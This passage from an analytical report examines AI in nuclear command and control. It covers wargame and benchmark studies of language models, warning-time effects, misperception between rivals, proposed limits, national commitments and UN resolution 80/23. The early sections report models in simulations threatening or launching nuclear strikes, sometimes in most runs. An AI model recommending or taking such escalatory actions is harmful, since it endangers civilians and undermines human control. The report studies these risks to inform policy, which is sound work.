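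GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in all eight games with a deadline and in only one of the six without. Time pressure seems to explain the difference, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about striking first, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

The games also produced miscalculations in the strict sense. In a standoff due to end on turn 12, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It correctly noted that GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, but wrongly took this as a sign that its rival was losing resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

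*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a role closer to an adviser's. It comes from researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on language models for the American military. The benchmark has 151 short scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. In each scenario, a model has to recommend one option to a real country. In the escalation scenarios, it can recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

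Eight models answered each of 9,514 versions of the scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

A fourth study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), tested how language affects a model's advice. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a two-country game. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, the other side could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the English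 instructions also told it to write out all its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when they told it to write the analysis in Japanese. Three other models also launched less often in Japanese in at least one scenario, while the remaining five launched in most runs whatever the language.

| Study | Models and runs | Task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 simulations | Run one of eight countries for 14 days | 0 to 0.21 per cent of actions, or about 7 per cent without safety training |
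| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Lead one nuclear power against another | Limited strike or higher in 95 per cent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, 5 answers to each prompt | Recommend one of five options | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Touchent | 9 models, 30 runs per scenario and language | Advise a side that cannot suffer retaliation | 0 to 100 per cent of runs |

### What the simulations show about a real adviser

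Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in Touchent's game, reached the level of a nuclear strike in nine of its 14 appearances in Payne's, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. The researchers may have used different settings, but most of the difference must come from the tasks. Asking how warlike a language model is makes little sense without describing the question, the options and what counts as winning.

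A real AI adviser would face the same problem, because somebody has to write its instructions. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some scenarios, one saying that the country's survival was in danger and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. A frightened official might easily add such sentences without meaning to influence the advice.

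The answers also varied between runs of the same scenario. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, so someone who already wants to make a threat can soon find support for it. Staff could guard against this by running every question many times and showing leaders the whole spread of answers, but that would not make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often.

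None of the four studies measured how people would respond to the models' advice. In a real crisis, generals, diplomats and intelligence officers would argue over a recommendation before a president acted on it. There are also few human results to compare with the models' choices. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios. They cite an American–Chinese wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but players in that game could not use nuclear weapons. A few human teams in the cyber wargames did use nuclear weapons, but under very different rules.

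The models also had nothing to lose. Payne suggests that human restraint may depend partly on fear, which helped to stop Kennedy and Khrushchev from going further in 1962. Rivera and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that models learn from scholarship on international relations, which covers how wars escalate far more than how they calm down. Neither idea has been tested. Newer models have replaced most of those in the studies and may behave differently.

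The simulations therefore give good reason to distrust a single recommendation from a language model, but they do not show how often such a model would push a real leader towards war. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are unlikely to follow a machine against their own judgement. That is probably right, but a machine whose advice matches their judgement may be more dangerous. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) argues that a recommendation is especially likely to seem authoritative if it fits what people already believe. Automation bias would then strengthen a mistake that the leader was already inclined to make.

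### Using models to understand escalation

Planners can use the same technology to question their own assumptions. Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, thinks Payne's abstract games offer limited insight into how a real war would escalate. He gives models more concrete scenarios, such as an American–Chinese war over Taiwan in 2030, together with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. He runs each scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions.

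In his simulations, countries tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a conventional campaign, well before their own survival is at stake. They usually strike a limited number of military targets, and the fighting most often ends in a stalemate, a pause or a bargain. Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most likely. This agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had been exposed to lessons from wargames before the simulations.

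Sensitivity to wording does less harm here than in a crisis, because a planner with months to spare can vary the wording, see which conclusions still hold and discuss the rest with colleagues. If the model's output includes a path to war that nobody had considered, people can judge whether it is plausible. This work could reduce miscalculation even if the model forecasts poorly.

Zatsepina reports several similar proposals, including using AI to train leaders for crises and to help them understand a rival's motives. She objects that such benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. This objection is strong against systems that two governments would have to share, but weaker against training and planning tools, which a government can use without its rival's cooperation.

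### Extra minutes and lost minutes

Hays hopes that AI could give leaders more time to decide by shortening the steps before the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. Detecting and assessing it takes six minutes, and sending the order and preparing to launch take seven, which leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. Software that cut detection and assessment to three minutes would give the leader 15.

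New weapons could take those minutes away. AI Frontiers estimates that hypersonic glide weapons leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, because they can steer around sensors and the defender detects them later. If the warning in the example came ten minutes later, the leader would have two minutes without the software and five with it. The software would still help, but the leader would have less time than before the software and the new weapons were introduced.

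A country with good warning satellites may lose less warning time than AI Frontiers suggests. A rocket has to carry the glider up, and an infrared satellite can detect the rocket's exhaust wherever the glider flies afterwards. But radar confirmation and a clear idea of the target would come late, so a leader might have nearly as much time to decide as before but less evidence.

AI Frontiers says these weapons use AI to navigate and steer. Keeping AI out of a country's own warning system would not slow them down.

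Leaders could also lose time because everyone expects a quicker response. Once a missile is in the air, its arrival sets the deadline, and a leader can spend any saved minutes thinking. Before anyone has fired, the pace depends on how quickly the two governments answer each other. An exchange of six moves lasts a day and a half if each response takes six hours, but only six hours if software cuts each response to an hour. This can happen even if neither government wants a faster crisis, because each may fear that its rival will act while it is still deliberating.

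Losing those hours could matter more than losing a few minutes at the end. AI Frontiers argues that people under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first days and were later dropped. A group that had to decide in an afternoon might have chosen one of them.

Some evidence from Russia suggests that a military may treat time saved by AI as a chance to act sooner. According to Zatsepina, Russian military planners value AI partly because it could shorten decisions, and Putin said in 2021 that success depends on the speed and accuracy of decision-making. His remark is weak evidence about nuclear decisions, because he was calling for AI to support commanders at all levels, particularly the tactical one.

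AI in warning systems can therefore lengthen the time for a decision if nothing else changes, but AI in weapons and elsewhere in the armed forces can shorten it. Neither AI Frontiers nor Zatsepina measures which effect is larger.

### Fear of a rival's AI

A state that fears its rival has an automated launch system, or software that can find hidden missiles, can miscalculate even if the rival has neither.

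The launchers leaving their bases illustrate how. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival is about to attack at 5 per cent, and thinks a rival planning an attack would move its launchers 90 per cent of the time. In past crises, a rival with no such plan moved them only 5 per cent of the time. Seeing them move therefore raises the chance of an attack to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49 per cent

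But if the rival fears AI tracking, it may move its launchers in 60 per cent of crises only to protect them. Replacing the last 0.05 with 0.6 lowers the chance to about 7 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how an analyst with perfect satellite pictures could overestimate the danger sevenfold by misunderstanding why the rival moves its launchers. A program trained on past crises would make the same mistake.

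Because governments can see so little of a rival's AI, they may also exaggerate its lead. AI Frontiers notes that during the Cold War, Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles, and were wrong both times. Leaders may react more strongly to falling behind in AI than in nuclear weapons. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but AI Frontiers argues that no leader would accept so large a gap in AI, because many believe the winner will take everything.

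Zatsepina describes this as a security dilemma, in which one state sees another's defensive measures as threats. Russian leaders present Western military AI as a danger to their country and call for Russia to catch up. She accepts that some of their claims about Russia's progress may be exaggerated, but a rival that takes them seriously may still respond.

Evidence about what a rival is doing could reduce the fear. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Secret projects would not appear in these requests, so the study can't prove that China has none. But it suggests that assuming Beijing is automating its nuclear decisions goes well beyond the public record.

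### Different ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina mainly argues that AI may misread a rival because rival states mean different things by deterrence. The Western idea centres on threatening a response. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" and covers nuclear and conventional weapons, diplomacy and information operations, in peace as well as war. It includes acting early to hold an opponent back. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia also aims to keep opponents unsure about the scale, time and place of its retaliation.

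Suppose Russia moved nuclear weapons during a conventional war as a warning meant to stop the fighting from spreading. A Western program built on the assumption that states move such weapons only when they intend to use them would report preparations for an attack. A Russian program might then classify the West's defensive response as the aggression Moscow had been trying to prevent. Both programs would be working as designed, and Zatsepina considers this a case of inadvertent escalation.

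Her argument is conceptual. She draws on Russian doctrine, official statements and scholarship, and makes no claim about what software Russia has installed. But she quotes experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research centre who wanted AI to analyse the military and political situation to inform decisions about strategic nuclear forces, and officials to make the final choice.

People already make this mistake without AI. Zatsepina cites Western analysts who assume that Russian strategists think as they do. A well-informed program might help by reminding an official how Russian doctrine differs. Jensen and colleagues found some sign of this in a small sample. When a model advised China, a quarter of its answers mentioned the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

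A model can describe a state's doctrine accurately and still be wrong about when the government will follow it. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only about 10 per cent when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. The gap may reflect real differences in strategy or a stereotype in the models' training data. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which. If the cause is a false stereotype, analysts who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour would expect an attack too often.

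Better training data would not fully solve the problem either, because a state that deliberately keeps its thresholds vague gives analysts and their software no clear rule to learn. A program would be most useful if it offered several explanations of a rival's move and listed the evidence that would distinguish them. A single confident estimate of the rival's intentions would hide the disagreement that leaders most need to know about.

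### Human leaders and the path to war

AI Frontiers argues that governments are very unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, but that AI is still making human leaders more likely to start a nuclear war.

The first claim rests mainly on politics. Leaders do not willingly give up their most important decision, and in China the power to order nuclear use belongs to one man. Militaries also need AI less for nuclear war. In conventional war, they use it to find and strike thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may welcome automation because they distrust their soldiers, but this does not necessarily contradict the claim. A ruler might want machines to carry out his orders reliably and still insist on giving those orders himself.

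The second claim rests on the arms race, misperception and shorter decision times. AI Frontiers supports it largely with history. Before the First World War, for example, many people mistakenly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker rather than the defender, and this belief helped to drive the rush to war in 1914. Leaders today could make a similar mistake about AI. The comparison shows that this danger is plausible, but it does not show how much AI has raised the risk.

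Much of that risk comes from outside nuclear command and control. A country could keep all AI out of its NC3 and still face faster weapons, fake images of a crisis and a rival's exaggerated fear of its software. These dangers are reasons to object to military AI in general more than to any particular NC3 program. Advice to leaders is the main exception, because a government can choose whether a language model is used at all in the conference where a president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

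## Proposed limits and what governments have promised

One possible limit is to keep language models out of the conference where a president decides on nuclear use. Specialists' proposals range from a moratorium on neural networks to little more than careful management. The limit someone prefers depends largely on which part of the critics' argument they accept. The table lists the most restrictive position first.

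| Position | What it would exclude | Premise it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Neural networks in critical NC3 functions | Nobody can show that they are reliable enough |
| Case-by-case approval | Automated launch, and other uses that fail most of a list of tests | The risk depends on the use |
| Limit on measured risk | Anything that makes a mistaken launch more likely than a set figure | Analysts can estimate that likelihood |
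| Ban on automated launch | Machines that can order nuclear use | A person's approval is the most important safeguard |
| Fail-safe reviews | Nothing in advance | Accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw |
| Managed adoption | Little beyond automated launch | The benefits justify some risk |

Some of these positions are compatible. A government could ban automated launch, review its systems regularly and still judge every other use separately.

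### Moratorium or case-by-case approval

Saltini bases her proposed moratorium on the argument that neural networks are too unreliable and opaque for critical nuclear functions. The moratorium could therefore make sense even if AI would strengthen deterrence a little. A government could also lift it if engineers found better ways to test the software.

Deciding which functions are critical is difficult. Declaring an attack clearly is critical and scheduling radar repairs clearly isn't, but Pathfinder, which combines data from hundreds of sensors for NORAD, could fall on either side, depending on how much officers rely on the picture it produces. A moratorium would also give up any safety gains from learned filters, which might make fewer mistakes than existing software.

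Lin would judge each use separately. He considers AI in the launch decision absurd and AI in a word processor uncontroversial, and offers five principles for the many uses in between. People should remain the most important element of nuclear command. Governments should assess AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture (their forces, doctrine and priorities). They should not rely on international agreements to limit a rival's AI, but they can reduce the risks of their own AI through restraint. They should also look for uses of AI that strengthen human control.

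To guide that restraint, Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Companies are developing something similar for civilian use.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- They can check the output against a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- An independent safeguard can contain the worst failures.

Lin argues that a use of AI makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets. Predictive maintenance could meet all six. Choosing targets in peacetime fits them better than choosing targets during a war, because planners have time to examine the program's suggestions.

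Counting how many of the six conditions a use meets can mislead, however. A language model that advises a president during an attack arguably meets three, because companies sell similar products, the president could decide without it, and human advisers could reject a bad answer. But it fails the other three, because the stakes are high, time is short and there is no right answer. Lin regards recommending courses of action as one of the riskier uses. A safer rule would reject any use that fails certain conditions. For example, a government could refuse any high-stakes use whose output people have no time to check.

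The principle about posture suggests a limit on missiles rather than software. Lin observes that a country without missiles in silos would have less need to launch on warning, and so would face less danger from a mistaken warning. This would be true whether the mistake came from a neural network, a faulty chip or a training tape. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos.

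His examples of AI that strengthens human control concern the people who handle nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously evaluates them for signs of unreliability, such as debts, crimes, drug use or security violations. AI could search these records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help to control access to weapons by recognising people, such as by the way they walk. Because very few of these people are dangerous, most of the flags would probably be false, just as most missile alarms are. But a reviewer can take weeks to investigate a colleague's finances, far longer than the minutes a warning officer has to assess an alarm. Both measures would make unauthorised use of the weapons less likely without affecting what an enemy expects.

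### Limits on risk and limits on launch

Saltini and Pan, who recommended event trees, want governments to regulate the risk itself, as they do with nuclear power stations. A limit on risk would apply equally to people, old software and AI, so it would allow a neural network that made a mistaken launch less likely and rule out a rules-based program that made one more likely.

Suppose a government sets the limit at one mistaken launch in a million years, and its warning system raises one false alarm a year. For an alarm to cause a launch, the warning crew, a check against a second sensor and the country's leaders must all fail to stop it. If each fails one time in 100, and independently, the yearly risk is

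0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This just meets the limit. Now suppose that one AI program prepares both the crew's display and the second check, so that when the crew misses the error, the check misses it half the time. The yearly risk becomes

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005

That is one in 20,000, or 50 times the limit, although each safeguard might still look excellent when tested separately.

The figures in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Nuclear power regulators have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record of leaders receiving convincing false alarms. A precise limit could therefore give officials unjustified confidence in a number based mostly on guesses. The method is more useful for comparing two designs, or for finding safeguards that share a weakness, than for certifying that a system is safe.

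A ban on automated launch does not require such estimates. It has the widest support of all the proposals, partly because governments would give up so little by accepting it. Lin's claim that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision goes slightly too far, because Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would have let software authorise a response the president had chosen in advance. No government is known to have adopted their idea.

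The ban would need a careful definition. The Soviet Perimeter system would have complied only if the officers in its bunker could refuse to launch. The ban would allow Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode but not their automatic mode, even though a president could switch between them during a crisis. It would also do little to stop a leader from approving a launch because of false information.

### Reviews and managed adoption

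The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that promises of human control are not enough if leaders depend on assessments written by AI, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up. In September 2026 it called on all nuclear-armed countries to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

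Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that people made the central judgements and that engineers could test the technology adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. It adds that the developers of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A useful review would therefore need experts in both fields.

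Such reviews would address the concerns of normal accident theory well, because reviewers could study how systems affect one another instead of approving one program at a time. They might find, for example, that the warning display and the intelligence summary depend on the same model. They could also examine AI outside NC3, which a moratorium on NC3 software would miss. However, a government could ignore their findings. Independent reviewers would also be hard to find, since few people outside the armed forces know enough about nuclear command to judge it. Secrecy would keep most of the results from the public.

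Supporters of managed adoption think AI's benefits justify some risk. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre come close to this view in a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, which argued that AI could strengthen deterrence through better warning and more resilient forces. Peters would keep AI away from launch decisions but use it to study escalation. In India, ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that the government cannot risk a rigid doctrine while China and Pakistan modernise, and should upgrade its command systems to preserve its ability to retaliate.

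The case for managed adoption is strongest for communications and for software that sorts routine sensor data. It is weaker when supporters treat all uses of AI in NC3 alike, because the benefits of better message routing do not justify letting a language model advise a president. It also depends on armed forces restraining themselves when they fear a rival is moving faster.

### National promises

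In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Lin quotes, the United States made a fairly broad promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In the same year, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. In a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States made a promise similar to the American one.

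The three governments repeated the joint promise on 31 October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025). The promise therefore survived the change of administration in Washington.

The word "informing" is important because it presumably means that people should keep a role in producing the warning data and staff advice that inform a president's decision. But Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. Even on a generous reading, the promise only prevents machines from replacing people at these stages, and people could still rely on machines.

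Britain's wording leaves more room for AI, because a prime minister who ordered a launch on the advice of a faulty program would still be exercising political control.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This matters because the two countries agree on so little about nuclear arms, but the affirmation covers only the final decision. It was also a statement rather than a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

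In the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets a general standard but doesn't prohibit any particular program. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Lin finds such phrases more reassuring than "in the loop" because they direct attention to what people do, but "appropriate" has no fixed meaning.

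India has made a broader and vaguer statement. According to ORF, it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential when armed forces use AI. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, given how firmly politicians control the weapons.

### Resolution 80/23

In the summer of 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments on the General Assembly's first resolution about AI in nuclear command. Mexico's delegate presented the draft in October and assured them that it would create no new mechanism and need no budget, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23.

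The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that AI could reduce human control, distort the information behind decisions and shorten the time to respond. It also mentions malfunctions, intrusion, automation bias and hallucinations, any of which could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

The Assembly then demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control, explain how it will work in practice, and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. The resolution is not legally binding, although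 it uses the word "demands".

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against.

The United States, Britain and France opposed the draft, saying jointly that it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The objection has some merit, because the only benefits the text mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification, and it does not discuss whether AI could reduce false alarms or keep communications working. Some governments that did not oppose the draft had similar doubts. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan explains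 that it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also objected that malfunction and intrusion are general digital risks, not specific to AI.

Still, the resolution would not rule out any of those benefits. A state could use AI to filter false missile tracks and comply fully, as long as it kept people in charge of the result. The three governments also repeated their promise of human control in the statement explaining their opposition, so they were not rejecting the main principle.

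Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that nuclear-weapon states also wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The American government was also turning against international rules for AI. It had supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024, but voted against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its warning that the 2025 resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That warning was about a different resolution, but the same attitude may have influenced this vote.

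Russia's stated reason, according to Mennesson and Harjani, was that it was premature to discuss the subject in the General Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. The argument is compatible with human control, and the states that own the systems know the most about them. But it would leave other countries that could suffer from a nuclear war without a say until the nuclear-weapon states chose to begin talks. Russia also seems reluctant to accept any limits on military AI. Acheson (2025) reports in *Tech Won't Save Us* that, in the wider debate that October, Russia said it had heard no convincing argument for restricting weapons that use AI.

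China only abstained, but its reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and noted that countries differ in how they run their command systems and how much they disclose about them. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original draft's ambition while trying to win over nuclear-weapon states. Egypt said those states "still elected to turn their back", and none of them voted for the resolution.

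A year later, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeated the call. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has 75 parties. On 4 December 2026, at the end of its first review conference, they urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI and other new technologies in nuclear command. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story on 95.5 WSB, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, though 46 countries came as observers.

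*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that a few days earlier Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, had told a forum of campaigners that AI could leave less time for decisions and fewer chances to calm a crisis. He also acknowledged possible benefits, such as identifying threats more accurately. He warned that governments would have to track how complex software behaves as well as what other countries intend. The conference shows that concern extends well beyond specialists, but its parties own no nuclear weapons, so their call does not bind any nuclear-armed state.

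### Uses that the promises leave open

| Commitment | Automated launch | Warning | Decision support | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint American, British and French promise | People keep control | People stay involved, but may rely on AI | People stay involved, but may rely on AI | People stay involved in carrying out orders |
| British promise of political control | People keep control | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
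| Biden–Xi affirmation | People keep control | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Resolution 80/23, not binding | Systems must not start a decision on their own | Human control and oversight, undefined | Human control and oversight, undefined | Human control and oversight, undefined |

All four commitments rule out letting a machine decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, but none clearly limits how far a warning officer or a president may depend on AI. Resolution 80/23 is the broadest, since it applies to the whole command system, but it leaves each government to decide what "control" and "oversight" mean. Switzerland similarly objected that the text did not address the particular problems of human control over nuclear weapons.

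These omissions matter because governments and military writers are interested in the uses that the promises leave open. ORF reproduces a comparison by Saltini of how Americans, Chinese and Russians discuss AI in NC3. All three want to use it for early warning and to support command decisions, and Russian sources also mention planning for retaliation. Some Chinese strategists worry about trusting AI too much. The comparison covers ambitions, not working systems, but it suggests that a rule limited to the launch decision would affect few of the projects governments want.

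Some dangerous uses fall outside all four commitments. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, the victim might see the attack as the start of a nuclear war, even though no AI had entered NC3 and a person still controlled every nuclear weapon. Pakistan's objection to the resolution is persuasive here, whatever its motive.

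### Why compliance is hard to check

Nuclear arms control has usually limited things that other countries could see. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, and observe missile tests. Lin argues that AI is different because developers work indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. Inspectors could learn what a computer was doing only by reading the code running on it, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

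Even if a government gave inspectors honest access to its software, it could replace a program an hour after they left. Inspectors could have a complete copy of a neural network and still not know how it would respond to an unfamiliar event. The government would also hesitate to show them anything, because details of the software could help an enemy attack it.

The number of systems also makes inspection harder. Suppose inspectors could examine 20 randomly chosen programmes out of about 200 American ones, and the government had hidden a forbidden system in one of the 200. They would have a 10 per cent chance of examining the right programme. If they recognised a disguised system only half the time, their chance of catching it would be 5 per cent.

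But verification matters less if a state has its own reasons to comply. Let B be what a government expects to gain by secretly breaking a limit, and C the harm it expects to suffer from the extra risk of accidents. It has reason to keep the limit, even if nobody is watching, when

C > B

If the critics are right, the accident risk AI adds outweighs its deterrent benefit for a state with a secure arsenal. Such a state would lose little by accepting a limit on automated launch or on unreliable warning software, even if its rivals cheated. This reasoning supports unilateral restraint more than it supports a treaty.

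The argument is weaker for a state that doubts its ability to retaliate, since that state may gain more from automation and accept more danger. It is weakest for AI that could find a rival's submarines or mobile missiles, because the owner might gain a large military advantage while much of the danger would fall on others. Lin's principle about agreements mainly concerned that kind of AI, and his pessimism seems justified in that case.

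A state can also keep to a limit out of self-interest without convincing its rivals that it has. Confidence-building measures would mainly serve to reassure those rivals.

### What could build confidence without inspections

A government could begin by explaining its promise of human control in detail. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, a government might declare that no AI assessment can trigger a missile attack conference until officers have confirmed it with sensor data that the AI has not processed. Rivals could not check the rule directly, but the country's own officers would know what to refuse, and legislators and fail-safe reviewers would have a specific rule to examine.

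Words alone would probably not reassure a suspicious rival very much. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a state has automated its launch system at 20 per cent. It thinks that a state without such a system would certainly promise human control, and that a state with one would make the same promise 80 per cent of the time, since lying costs little. Hearing the promise lowers the rival's estimate to

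(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent

A more revealing and more helpful step would be to invite foreign observers to an exercise in which officers assess a false alarm and decide whether to pass it on. Suppose the rival thinks that a state without automated launch would offer such an invitation 60 per cent of the time, and a state with it only 20 per cent of the time, for fear of exposure. The invitation would then lower the rival's estimate of the probability that the state has automated launch from 20 to about 8 per cent. The exercise could still be staged, and real procedures might be too secret to show, so the observers would learn about the human roles but not the software.

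Talks could at least reduce confusion about terms. Lin welcomes informal meetings between experts from the nuclear powers, who can pass their conclusions to their governments. Such meetings could settle whether "human control" includes the assessment of warning data, which present promises leave unclear. Lin also describes a declaration on responsible military AI that the Biden administration asked other countries to support. Each state could interpret its central terms, such as "responsible" and "appropriate", for itself, which made the declaration easier to join but less informative about what any member would do.

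Governments could also give each other better notice of missile tests, space launches and exercises. A shared channel that delivered notices directly to warning centres might have prevented the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, and it would help officers whether or not they used AI. It would be especially useful if their software had been trained on past launches and a new launch was unlike any of them.

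However, the United States and Russia both keep their launch plans deliberately vague, and may fear that publishing their procedures in detail would help an enemy plan around them. Pakistan's point about different levels of disclosure also applies, because a country that relies on secrecy to protect a small arsenal would give up much more by being open.

The easiest measures to verify are those that limit the weapons themselves. If a country removed its silo-based missiles, rivals could confirm by satellite that the silos were empty, without needing to know what software produced the country's warnings. Its leaders would also have less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. But critics would say that the country was giving up forces an enemy now has to target, so its government would have to weigh that loss against the extra time its leaders would gain.
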